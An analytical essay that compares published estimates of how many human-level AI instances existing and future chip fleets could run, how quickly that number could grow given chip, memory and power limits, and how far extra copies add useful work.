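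Davidson then supposed that GPT-5 would have ten times as many weights and be trained on ten times as much text. Training would take 100 times as much compute, but running the model would take only ten times as much per token, so OpenAI could run ten times as many copies, or 3 million. Another step of the same size would give 30 million copies of GPT-6. Epoch AI estimates that the actual GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion weights per token, fewer than the 500 billion Davidson had assumed for GPT-4.

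Lukas Finnveden, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, worked out the general formula in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023). Training on one token costs about three times as much as running the model on it, because the computer must also work backwards through the network to find how to adjust each weight. Finnveden assumed 20 tokens of training text per weight, a ratio that DeepMind researchers recommended after training a model called Chinchilla. If a model has *p* weights and takes *N* seconds to train, the same chips can afterwards process

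tokens per second = 3 × 20 × *p* / *N*

The compute needed to use one weight cancels out. Davidson's inputs, 500 billion weights and 115 days, give 3 million tokens per second, as expected. A model with 10¹⁴ weights that took a year to train would give 200 million tokens per second. A larger model takes more compute to run, but the developer also needs more text to train it and therefore more chips to finish on time.

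Finnveden also estimated how many tokens the world could produce with the largest model it could train. He put the world's GPUs and similar chips at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s and assumed that training would use a quarter of them for a year, with half their arithmetic being useful. The model would have 1.1 × 10¹³ weights, and those chips could then process about 23 million tokens per second with it. (One line of his working has 1.6 × 10¹³ weights, which would give 16 million tokens per second, but his inputs give 1.1 × 10¹³.) If each instance processes 50 tokens per second, that is enough for roughly 500,000 instances.

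He calls this a rough lower bound, because a smaller model would cost less to run and many of the world's chips would be free to run it. But he acknowledges that many GPUs have too little memory for such a large model, and that a quarter of the world's computing power is probably too much to assume.

The forum writer devrandom estimated the number of instances from measured speeds instead of FLOP in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024). A compute overhang exists when there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone develops the software. Meta trained Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, on a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. One H100 could run the model at about 2,000 tokens per second, so the cluster could produce about 48 million tokens per second. That is enough for 1.2 million instances at the 40 tokens per second that devrandom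 wanted for each. A commenter noticed that the original calculation had divided by 30 instead, which gave 1.6 million.

That slip matters much less than the assumption that a human-level model would take as little compute to run as Llama 3 70B. Meta was already training a model of about 400 billion weights at the time. If the compute per token rises in proportion to the number of weights, the same cluster could run only about 200,000 instances of the larger model.

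Other forecasts multiply the number of copies by their speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, suggested in 2024 that AI developers might soon run 100 million human-equivalents, and later at more than ten times human speed. Amodei, who knows Anthropic's plans as its chief executive, expects in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used for training will be able to run millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed, on clusters of the size projected for about 2027. But running more copies on the same chips makes each one slower, as the benchmarks of DeepSeek-R1 showed.

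### The ratio of training to running cost

All estimates of how many copies the training chips could run depend on the ratio of the computation used in training to the computation needed to run one copy for a year. This ratio gives the training computation in copy-years. Llama 3 70B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took as much computation as running the model on 45 trillion. A copy running continuously at 40 tokens per second processes 1.3 billion tokens a year, so the training was equivalent to about 36,000 copy-years.

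| Learner | Training | One copy | Training cost in copy-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human engineer, Byrnes | 20 years of growing up | One year of work | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15 trillion tokens | 40 tokens per second | 36,000 |
| GPT-4, with Davidson's inputs | 10 trillion tokens | 10 tokens per second | 95,000 |
| Human-level AI, Karnofsky | 10³⁰ FLOP | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 300 million |

The number of copies that can run at once is the number of copy-years divided by the training time in years. With Karnofsky's inputs, a developer that took a year to train the model could run 300 million copies at once. If training took 100 days, the developer must have had more chips and could run over a billion copies.

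In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes points out that a brain uses only about 20 times as much computation to grow from a newborn into a 20-year-old engineer as it does in one year of engineering. People learn from far less material than language models do. Epoch AI estimates that a worker reads, thinks and writes 240,000 tokens a day. At that rate, getting through 15 trillion tokens would take about 170,000 years.

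Byrnes doesn't have a full explanation for the difference. Some people argue that a network as large as the brain would learn best from millions of years of experience, and that humans stop much earlier only because they die first. He thinks this is partly true but probably not the main reason, since he doubts that the brain's memory is large enough and expects the brain to learn by different rules than a language model does.

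If an AI learned as efficiently as a person, the computation used to train it would be enough to run only 20 copies for a year. Millions of instances could still run, but only on chips that other people had bought for other purposes. Training would also be cheap enough for many more groups to attempt. Byrnes suggests that if a gaming PC can run such an AI, people could train one from scratch on ordinary hardware that nobody can trace. But one PC learning at human speed would need 20 years. To finish sooner, a developer would have to run the learning process faster or combine what many copies had learned.

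A 2024 project for an AI safety course shows how sensitive these forecasts are to the ratio of training compute to compute per token. The participants considered a 100-day training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 and counted 13.3 tokens per second as one human-equivalent. Keeping the ratio at GPT-3's 2020 level gave fewer than 8,000 human-equivalents, while keeping compute per token at GPT-4's level gave 6 billion. The first assumption is hard to defend because it implies that developers will never train a model on more text than GPT-3 had, but the second requires compute per token to stay the same while training compute grows about 10,000-fold.

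### Greenblatt's 20,000 experts

Karnofsky, Davidson and Finnveden all assume that running a model takes little computation compared with training it. Greenblatt, in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, argues that this could be wrong for the first AIs that match top human experts. He had seen early results for OpenAI's o3, which solved the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with more than a thousand attempts at each. If developers can reach a new level of ability by using more computation on every task, they may get there before they can run many copies.

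Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates the number of AI instances from the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing in a year, or $570,000 an hour. He assumes that this spending triples annually, which would bring it to about $15 million an hour after three years. A top expert costs $300 an hour, and Greenblatt supposes that the first AI to match one costs ten times as much, or $3,000 an hour. The budget would therefore pay for 5,000 such AIs running at once. Because they work all week and a person works about a quarter of it, he counts them as equivalent to 20,000 people.

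The number of human-equivalents depends almost entirely on the tenfold cost, which is assumed to illustrate the argument. The same budget would buy 200,000 human-equivalents if the AI cost the same as a person, and 2 million if it cost a tenth as much. Greenblatt doesn't expect the shortage to last long, and told a commenter that three months or less was plausible.

A company might also choose not to run all 20,000. If a slightly weaker model can do most of the work for a hundredth of the price, the company may do better with many copies of it and a few experts for the hardest problems. A single count of human-equivalents doesn't describe such a workforce well. One commenter similarly objected that an AI may be only slightly better than people at forming new ideas but enormously better at running experiments. Greenblatt replied that if the AI is at least as good as an expert at everything,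 the count is still a minimum.

Finnveden concludes almost the opposite of Greenblatt. He expects AI to contribute more than people to AI research even while each token is worth less than a second of a researcher's thought, because there will be so many tokens. The two arguments can be reconciled, since a system that makes a thousand mediocre attempts and keeps the best may look from outside like a single, very expensive expert. Finnveden said something similar in a later discussion of *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*.

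### Tokens in a working day

In October 2025 Epoch AI published an estimate of how many "digital workers" a company like OpenAI could run on tasks AI could already do. It first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 was producing. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, 44% of its total, and these could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day after allowing for poor utilisation. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that is very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures gave a similar result. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, and if these averaged 4,000 tokens each and other customers added a quarter to that usage, the total was 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two methods to reach an estimate of 19 trillion a day.

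The number of tokens a person uses in a day is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI tried two approaches. It first assumed that people think at around 380 words per minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. It then looked at how many tokens GPT-5 needs to do a person's work. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has a set of mostly software-related tasks with known completion times for people. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a working day.

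The table applies these figures, and two others, to the same 19 trillion tokens. Aschenbrenner's rate was per minute and Davidson's was per second, so the table converts both to an eight-hour day.

| What counts as a day's work | Tokens per day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, inner monologue at 100 tokens per minute | 48,000 | 400 million |
| Epoch AI, thinking at 380 words per minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
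| Davidson, 10 tokens per second | 288,000 | 66 million |
| METR's tasks, 100,000 tokens per hour of human work | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR's tasks, a million tokens per hour of human work | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI's headline figure is 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The headline figure is close to the middle of the METR range on a logarithmic scale. Giving equal weight to the estimate of 80 million based on thinking speed would raise it to about 25 million. Both 7 million and "tens of millions" are reasonable readings of the same evidence, and the choice between them depends on how much one trusts the comparison with human thought.

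Epoch AI also compared its estimate of 7 million digital workers with one based on the brain's computation. Dividing 10²⁵ FLOP a day by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for each brain gives about 100,000 workers, which Epoch AI describes as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate. But 7 million is only about 70 times 100,000, and a factor of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 million. The two counts also use different units, because the simulated brains run all day and the digital workers work eight hours. In eight-hour shifts, the brain calculation gives about 350,000 workers, so the gap is a factor of about 20.

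The method based on METR's tasks is better because it measures what the AI needs to complete a task. However, it covers only software tasks that GPT-5 can do. A harder task might take many more tokens, or be impossible however many GPT-5 used. Epoch AI notes that some tasks, such as translation, take GPT-5 far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

At $10 per million tokens, GPT-5 can do the equivalent of an hour of human work for $1 to $10 on tasks within its ability, while a software engineer might charge $50 to $100. GPT-5 therefore costs between a fifth and a hundredth as much as a person on these tasks, whereas Greenblatt assumed that an AI expert would cost ten times as much as a person. This difference alone accounts for a factor of 50 to 1,000 in the number of workers that a given budget buys. It also reflects the gap between an AI that can do some of an engineer's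 tasks and one that can do everything a top expert does.

### How many tokens the world's chips could produce

A later Epoch AI study, from May 2026, estimates the capacity of nearly all the world's chips of one generation. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 GPUs, which together made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI calculated how fast these GPUs together could run Kimi K2.6, an open model that stores a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token, if every user received at least 35 tokens per second.

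The number of AI instances that existing chips could run depends mainly on input length, because longer inputs need more arithmetic and larger KV caches. Epoch AI considered requests with 8,000, 25,000 and 128,000 tokens of input, each followed by 1,000 tokens of output. The longest inputs are typical of agents working through large amounts of code or documents.

| Input per 1,000 tokens written | Tokens written per second | Instances at 35 tokens per second | Workers at 240,000 tokens a day | Workers at 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day |
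|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 7.2 billion | 220 million to 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 2.2 billion | 65 to 650 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 180 million | 5 to 54 million |

The last three columns come from simple division and are not Epoch AI's estimates. The bottom row is the most relevant to AI workers, since a worker that stays on a job for hours builds up a long history. Even that row's figures may be too optimistic for difficult jobs, because Kimi K2.6 was well behind the best models of the time and a stronger model might use more weights per token.

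The top row also seems optimistic. Epoch AI calculated throughput from chip specifications, then adjusted the result to fit 111 benchmark runs of a nearly identical model. This reduced the output of a GB200 rack from about 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. That is still about 5,600 written tokens per second for each chip, four times what SemiAnalysis measured on GB300s running DeepSeek-R1 with inputs of the same length. Each user in the SemiAnalysis test received 95 tokens per second, compared with 35 in Epoch AI's estimate, which explains some of the difference. But Epoch AI acknowledges that its original calculation overestimated throughput in the benchmark runs fivefold on average, and that the fastest runs used much less than a full rack.

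Finnveden's estimate for a quarter of the world's chips was only 23 million tokens per second. This is lower than the figures in the table partly because there were fewer chips in 2023, but mainly because he assumed a much larger model. Training it would take a quarter of the world's computing power a year, and it would use about 340 times as many weights per token as Kimi K2.6. If human-level AI needs a model that large, the figures in the table are hundreds of times too high.

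### What companies already use

Counting workers by tokens alone can be misleading, as current usage shows. The newsletter Exponential View, cited by Epoch AI, estimates that all AI providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion per second. At 240,000 tokens per workday, that would equal 1.8 billion people, more than a third of the world's working-age population. Google alone reports 1.2 billion tokens per second. But most tokens are probably input, and many of Google's come from the summaries above its search results. If there are eight input tokens for every output token, worldwide output is about 550 million tokens per second, which would still equal 200 million workers.

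Figures from individual companies suggest the same thing. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI estimates that each employee's AI systems wrote about a million tokens a day, assuming they read 25 tokens for each one they wrote. Measured by thinking speed, that equals four full-time workers per employee, but measured by METR's tasks, it equals between an eighth of a day's work and slightly more than one day. The second estimate is more plausible, though nobody has measured how much work those tokens replaced. Some software engineers at Apple can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on AI, enough for about 5 million written tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

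Counts of running agents are much smaller than the counts derived from hardware. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that roughly 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. These would need only about 600 chips at the 51 conversations per GPU that DeepSeek achieved, though Anthropic's models are probably larger and its agents' histories longer. The figure excludes the company's customers and its other platforms, so it doesn't indicate how many agents its chips could support. It may depend more on how much work the staff had to hand over and could supervise.

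More instances don't always produce proportionally more work. In the discussion of *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, several readers doubted that a million copies of one model could work like a million people. Copies share the same blind spots, and experiments at the time had found only modest gains from combining many calls to a model. Devrandom answered that identical copies can share what any one of them learns, because the developer can apply one update to all of them. Sharing updates helps with training, but someone still has to divide a project into useful parts for a million copies.

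### One fleet measured in three ways

Applying several methods to the same fleet removes hardware differences from the comparison. This comparison uses the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025, and assumes that the company stops training models and serving customers and uses every chip to run AI workers. In practice, OpenAI used less than half of its computing power to run models in 2025.

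If the chips do as much useful arithmetic as Epoch AI assumed for GPT-5, the whole fleet performs about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s and produces 67 trillion tokens a day. The table compares three measures: Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a brain, the two million older GPUs needed to simulate 10¹⁴ synapses in real time, and the number of tokens in a working day.

| Measure | Human-equivalents running at once | Eight-hour workdays per day |
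|---|---|---|
| Real-time simulation of 10¹⁴ synapses | 0.85 | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain | 410,000 | 1.2 million |
| Tokens, by METR's tasks | 2.8 to 28 million | 8 to 84 million |
| Tokens, by thinking speed | 93 million | 280 million |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 100 million for the same chips. The spiking simulation copies the activity of individual cells, and the simulated network can't do any work. Newer chips might run somewhat more of these networks, but even if each chip were ten times as fast as the older ones, the fleet would run fewer than nine. H100-equivalents are not a useful unit for this simulation because they measure arithmetic, and the simulation does hardly any.

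The estimate of 410,000 brains assumes that the software exists and that memory doesn't limit the number. It would rise to 3.4 million with perfect use of the chips' 8-bit arithmetic. At Byrnes's limit of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per brain, the realistic estimate would be 4.1 million, which is within the range from METR's tasks.

Converting the token counts to computation makes that overlap less surprising. Epoch AI's figures imply about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a worker who uses 240,000 tokens in eight hours needs around 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s. That is below the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s that Carlsmith estimated by counting brain signals. Based on METR's tasks, a worker needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at the low end of that range. This fleet could therefore run several million workers without AI being more efficient than the brain could plausibly be, but only if an AI able to do all of a person's work used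 no more computation per hour than GPT-5 used on the software tasks it could already complete.

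## How quickly the number of instances could grow

After the first human-level AI is built, the number of instances would grow as its owner moved chips from other work, acquired more chips and found ways to run the model with less computation. A company can reassign its chips far sooner than a factory can make new ones, so the initial number of instances depends mostly on existing hardware and on how much computation each instance needs.

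### The case for a fast start

A company that has just trained a human-level AI already has the chips to run it and can copy the model in seconds, whereas each human engineer has to be trained separately. A trillion one-byte weights take up one terabyte, which a network link of 50 gigabytes per second can carry in 20 seconds. Copying a network of 10¹⁴ weights between clusters would take about four seconds, because each of the 556 B200s that hold it would receive only its own 180 gigabytes, over a separate link of the same speed.

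This is the main argument for expecting a compute overhang, and AI companies already have many chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. If a human-level AI worker needed no more computation than GPT-5 used on METR's software tasks, OpenAI's chips could run 2.8 million to 28 million such workers at once.

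### How many chips the owner could spare

The first human-level system may need far more than that. In Greenblatt's example, an AI expert costs $3,000 an hour to run. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or $1.8 million an hour, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That would pay for about 600 such experts if the company did nothing else. The $50 billion it planned to spend in 2026 would pay for 1,900, and is close to the $45 billion implied by Greenblatt's assumption of threefold annual growth.

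The owner would also want chips for research and for training the next model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly in 2025 between serving customers and research and development. Epoch AI found that customers accounted for a smaller share in 2024, about $1.8 billion of the $5.8 billion OpenAI spent on computing. Less than half of that year's research and development spending went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other research.

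If the same was true in 2025, training runs for finished models used at most a quarter of OpenAI's computing power on average, or about 435,000 H100-equivalents. If the new AI took as much computing power to run as GPT-5, those chips could run between 700,000 and 7 million human-equivalents. The half of OpenAI's chips that serves customers could run 1.4 to 14 million. Many of those customers would want to use the new AI in place of the older model, so they would not necessarily compete with it for chips.

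Competing uses reduce the starting number of instances by a factor of perhaps two to four. The cost of each task has a much larger effect. As a share of the cost of the person it replaces, Greenblatt's expert AI costs 50 to 1,000 times as much as GPT-5.

Demand from existing customers could still make chips hard to get. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure comes from rough proxies, such as Google's token counts, but GPU rental prices had also risen by about 30% that year.

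### How fast chip fleets are growing

OpenAI's fleet grew 3.7-fold in 2024, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000, and 4.5-fold in 2025. Its electrical capacity grew more slowly, from 0.2 gigawatts to 0.6 and then 1.9, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

The world's total was much larger but grew more slowly. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly three times as many as a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running, assuming that a chip takes three months to install. OpenAI used 11% of those 16 million, and the five labs together used 38%.

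The latest figures, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026, show a slightly lower rate, with the world's computing capacity growing 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate applied to all of 2026, the total sold would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Quarterly sales of new capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived. Epoch AI found signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Rubin sales.

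The H100-equivalent is an imperfect unit for counting instances because it measures only a chip's peak 8-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. In one year, arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, while capacity measured by Epoch AI's index for long agent tasks grew 4.6-fold.

One company's supply of chips can grow faster than the world's if it takes over chips that others were using. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI (now SpaceXAI). A company with the only human-level AI could probably outbid many other users. In the extreme case, if it started with OpenAI's fleet and rented every chip running at the end of 2025, it would have about nine times as many chips as it started with.

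That kind of growth can happen only once. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together use 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own computing power each year, while the world's total triples. Their share would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production.

### An illustration of growth over two years

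The table multiplies growth in a company's chip fleet by growth in the number of instances each chip can run. It illustrates possible growth and is not a forecast. The lower rate, 3.4-fold a year, assumes that the fleet grows 2.6-fold a year, like the world's total, and that better software and models cut running costs by a factor of 1.3 a year, the low end of the range implied by progress in training methods. The higher rate, 27-fold a year, assumes that the fleet quadruples each year, like OpenAI's, and that running costs fall by a factor of 6.7 a year, the high end of the price declines for a fixed test score after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

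The two starting points are Greenblatt's 20,000 human-equivalents and 5 million, which is near the middle of the range for the half of OpenAI's fleet that serves customers.

| Starting number | Growth per year | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.4-fold | 37,000 | 68,000 | 230,000 |
| 20,000 | 27-fold | 100,000 | 540,000 | 14 million |
| 5 million | 3.4-fold | 9.2 million | 17 million | 57 million |
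| 5 million | 27-fold | 26 million | 130 million | 3.6 billion |

The calculation assumes that the company keeps using the same share of its chips for these workers and runs them at the same speed. It also assumes that rates stay steady for two years and that AIs don't accelerate growth by improving chips or software. If human-level ability required a fixed number of separate weights, most of the software gains would disappear and growth would be closer to 2.6-fold a year.

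A company that starts with 20,000 human-equivalents would reach 5 million after about 20 months at the higher rate, or four and a half years at the lower one. A lower starting number would therefore delay growth to a given size, by an amount that depends on how quickly costs fall. Costs could fall unusually fast in the first year. If they fell 260-fold, as they did on ARC-AGI-1, and the fleet grew 2.6-fold, 20,000 human-equivalents would become 14 million within a year, though the ARC-AGI-1 saving started from an unusually wasteful setting.

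The figure of 3.6 billion is the least plausible in the table. If the company began with 870,000 H100-equivalents and had 16 times as many two years later, each H100-equivalent would need to run about 260 workers to reach that total. DeepSeek's service averaged 51 conversations per GPU in 2025, with a model that could not do most people's jobs.

### Memory, packaging and construction time

Human-level AI would give companies a strong reason to buy more chips, but manufacturers could not increase production immediately. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) identified high-bandwidth memory supply and advanced packaging as the two main limits on production through 2027. Advanced packaging joins this memory to the processor closely enough for data to move quickly between them.

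Production lines for both grew about 2.5-fold in 2024, and suppliers planned to expand them about 1.6-fold a year after that. Dean expected suppliers to exceed their plans and double capacity each year, but he expected chip production to grow only 1.65-fold a year because newer chips are harder to make. He also expected each unit of chip area to become 1.35 times as powerful each year, so the computing power produced would grow about 2.2-fold a year. AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2023, so the supply of silicon wafers was not yet a problem. Dean thought wafers would become the limit after 2027 and slow growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year.

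Growth has been somewhat faster than he predicted. He forecast 18 million H100-equivalents in the world by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that 20 million had been sold. Shipments can also jump when a new generation of chips arrives. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, up 65% from the quarter before. Because these included more powerful models, the total computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

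Chips also need buildings and electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that developers have taken the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years. According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and its computing capacity every seven months. These rates imply that computing capacity per watt grows by a factor of about 1.4 each year.

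New power supplies can take longer to build than data centers. In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a rapid expansion using gas or solar power would take three to five years from the decision to build. It expected power to limit the growth of AI training before chip manufacturing did. The largest sites have grown since then, which shows that developers have found enough power so far, but not that they could find enough if they suddenly doubled their plans.

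Most growth in the first year would therefore come from existing chips and from factories, buildings and power supplies already under construction. Investment prompted by the new AI would not add much until the second year or later. Annual investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that once the leading labs run out of other users' chips to take over, investment would have to more than double each year for the labs to keep quadrupling their computing power annually. Investment could grow that fast only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

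### Electricity per instance

If each instance needed 20 kilowatts, electricity would tightly limit the number of instances. Even 5 terawatts, which is more electricity than the whole world produces, would run only 250 million instances, fewer than one for every person in the United States.

Existing systems use much less than 20 kilowatts per human-equivalent for the work they can do. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts, divided among 2.8 to 28 million human-equivalents, is 70 to 700 watts each. The calculation from Epoch AI's figures gives a result in the same range. If 3.4 million Blackwell chips served 14 million agents with long histories, each agent would use about 400 watts. At 70 to 700 watts each, 5 terawatts would run 7 to 70 billion human-equivalents.

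Dean projected 60 gigawatts for AI worldwide by the end of 2027, which is a more useful figure than the world's total electricity because AI will not get all of that. The 60 gigawatts would run about 90 to 900 million human-equivalents if all of it went to running them.

But 20 kilowatts is far too low for the kind of AI that Greenblatt describes. OpenAI's spending and average electrical capacity in 2025 imply that $1 an hour paid for about 0.6 kilowatts. An AI expert that costs $3,000 an hour would therefore use nearly 2 megawatts, and 60 gigawatts would run only about 32,000 of them. Both the starting number of instances and the limit set by electricity depend mostly on how much computation a human-level worker needs.

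Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures how many AI agents a system can serve per megawatt while keeping them above a set speed. The benchmark replays recorded coding sessions of up to 200 turns. Racks of linked chips served more agents per megawatt than single servers, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips served more than the previous generation. These figures count only the power drawn by the chips and their memory. A whole data centre typically needs about twice its chips' rated power, so the number of agents per megawatt of total power would be much lower.

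NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims that a next-generation Rubin rack can process up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300 rack when running DeepSeek V4 Pro. This is far above the 2.2-fold gain per chip on Epoch AI's index. The 30-fold figure is for the most favourable point in the comparison, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result.

### Published projections

Dean's forecast is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Dean projects that the leading company's computing power will grow 3.4-fold a year, because the world's total grows 2.25-fold and the company's share 1.5-fold. In the forecast, the company uses only about 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers. Dean thinks it would gain little from running more, because it would already have plenty of them but too few chips for their experiments,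 which take up 35% of its computing power by the end of 2027.

| | Early 2027 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips running AI researchers, H100-equivalents | 400,000 | 1 million |
| Size of the model, weights | 10 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Copies | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second for each copy | 230 | 430 |

Dean's summary gives a final count of about a million copies, each at 50 times human thinking speed, but his detailed table gives 600,000. In the table, the number of copies only doubles, because the company uses much of the improvement to make each copy faster. Total output rises 3.7-fold in nine months, or about 5.8-fold a year.

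In his summary, Dean equates human thinking with 10 words, or about 13 tokens, per second. By that measure, the researchers' output grows from the equivalent of 5 million people to 19 million. This is within the range of the illustration above, where 5 million becomes 12 to 59 million after nine months. The hardware part of the forecast has been fairly accurate so far. The assumption that a much better model could also be a fifth of the size depends on the scenario's very rapid progress in software, and Dean describes this part as more speculative.

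Amodei forecasts millions of fast instances in about 2027 but gives no rate of growth afterwards. The low end of this forecast, one million instances at ten times human speed, would equal 10 million people by thinking speed, which is between Dean's figures for early and late 2027. But Amodei assumes that the company runs the model on all the resources used to train it, while Dean sets aside 6% of the company's total to run AI researchers. Running them on every chip in Dean's forecast would give the equivalent of about 320 million people.

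### Whether more copies do more work

More copies help most with jobs that don't depend on one another, such as translating separate documents or answering separate customers. Large projects usually include steps that must wait for earlier results. If a fraction *s* of the work has to happen in sequence, and *N* copies divide the rest perfectly, they finish faster than one copy by a factor of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *s*)

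Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to estimate how much faster a program runs with extra processors. By the same law, if a tenth of a task is sequential, ten copies of an AI finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, a thousand copies 9.9 times, and a million copies still less than ten times.

Faster copies can get past this limit because they also speed up the sequential steps. Dean estimates that 1,000 of the specialised chips he expects in 2027 could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. If a tenth of a project's work must be done in sequence, the 440,000 slow copies would finish it about ten times as fast as a single slow copy, and the 1,000 fast copies would finish it about 300 times as fast. Dean expects companies to prefer speed more strongly in 2028 because extra copies will add less and less.

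Thinking faster doesn't help when the copies have to wait for something else. A drug trial takes as long as the patients' bodies take to respond, and an experiment in training an AI model occupies chips for days or weeks. This is why Dean's company gives far more chips to experiments than to its AI researchers. Adding researchers would take chips away from the experiments they were waiting for.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Averaging a thousand people's estimates of a quantity mostly cancels out their errors if the errors are independent, but helps much less if they are correlated. When any two estimates have a correlation of *s*, the formula above also gives the number of independent estimates that *N* of them are worth. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent estimators, and adding more copies hardly helps.

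The operator can reduce this correlation by giving copies different information or by using several different models. Tests that catch errors help even more. If a program can check a proof or run a piece of code, one correct attempt in a thousand is enough, and the other 999 waste only computation. Many jobs have no such test, and a thousand copies doing one of them may all give the same wrong answer.

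Running more copies also can't add an ability that every copy lacks. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including the two highest scorers on its capability index, on real tasks from its staff's work. According to *Our latest work*, none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A company could run millions of copies of these models on existing chips, but if they all fail at the same step of a job, a person still has to do that step each time.
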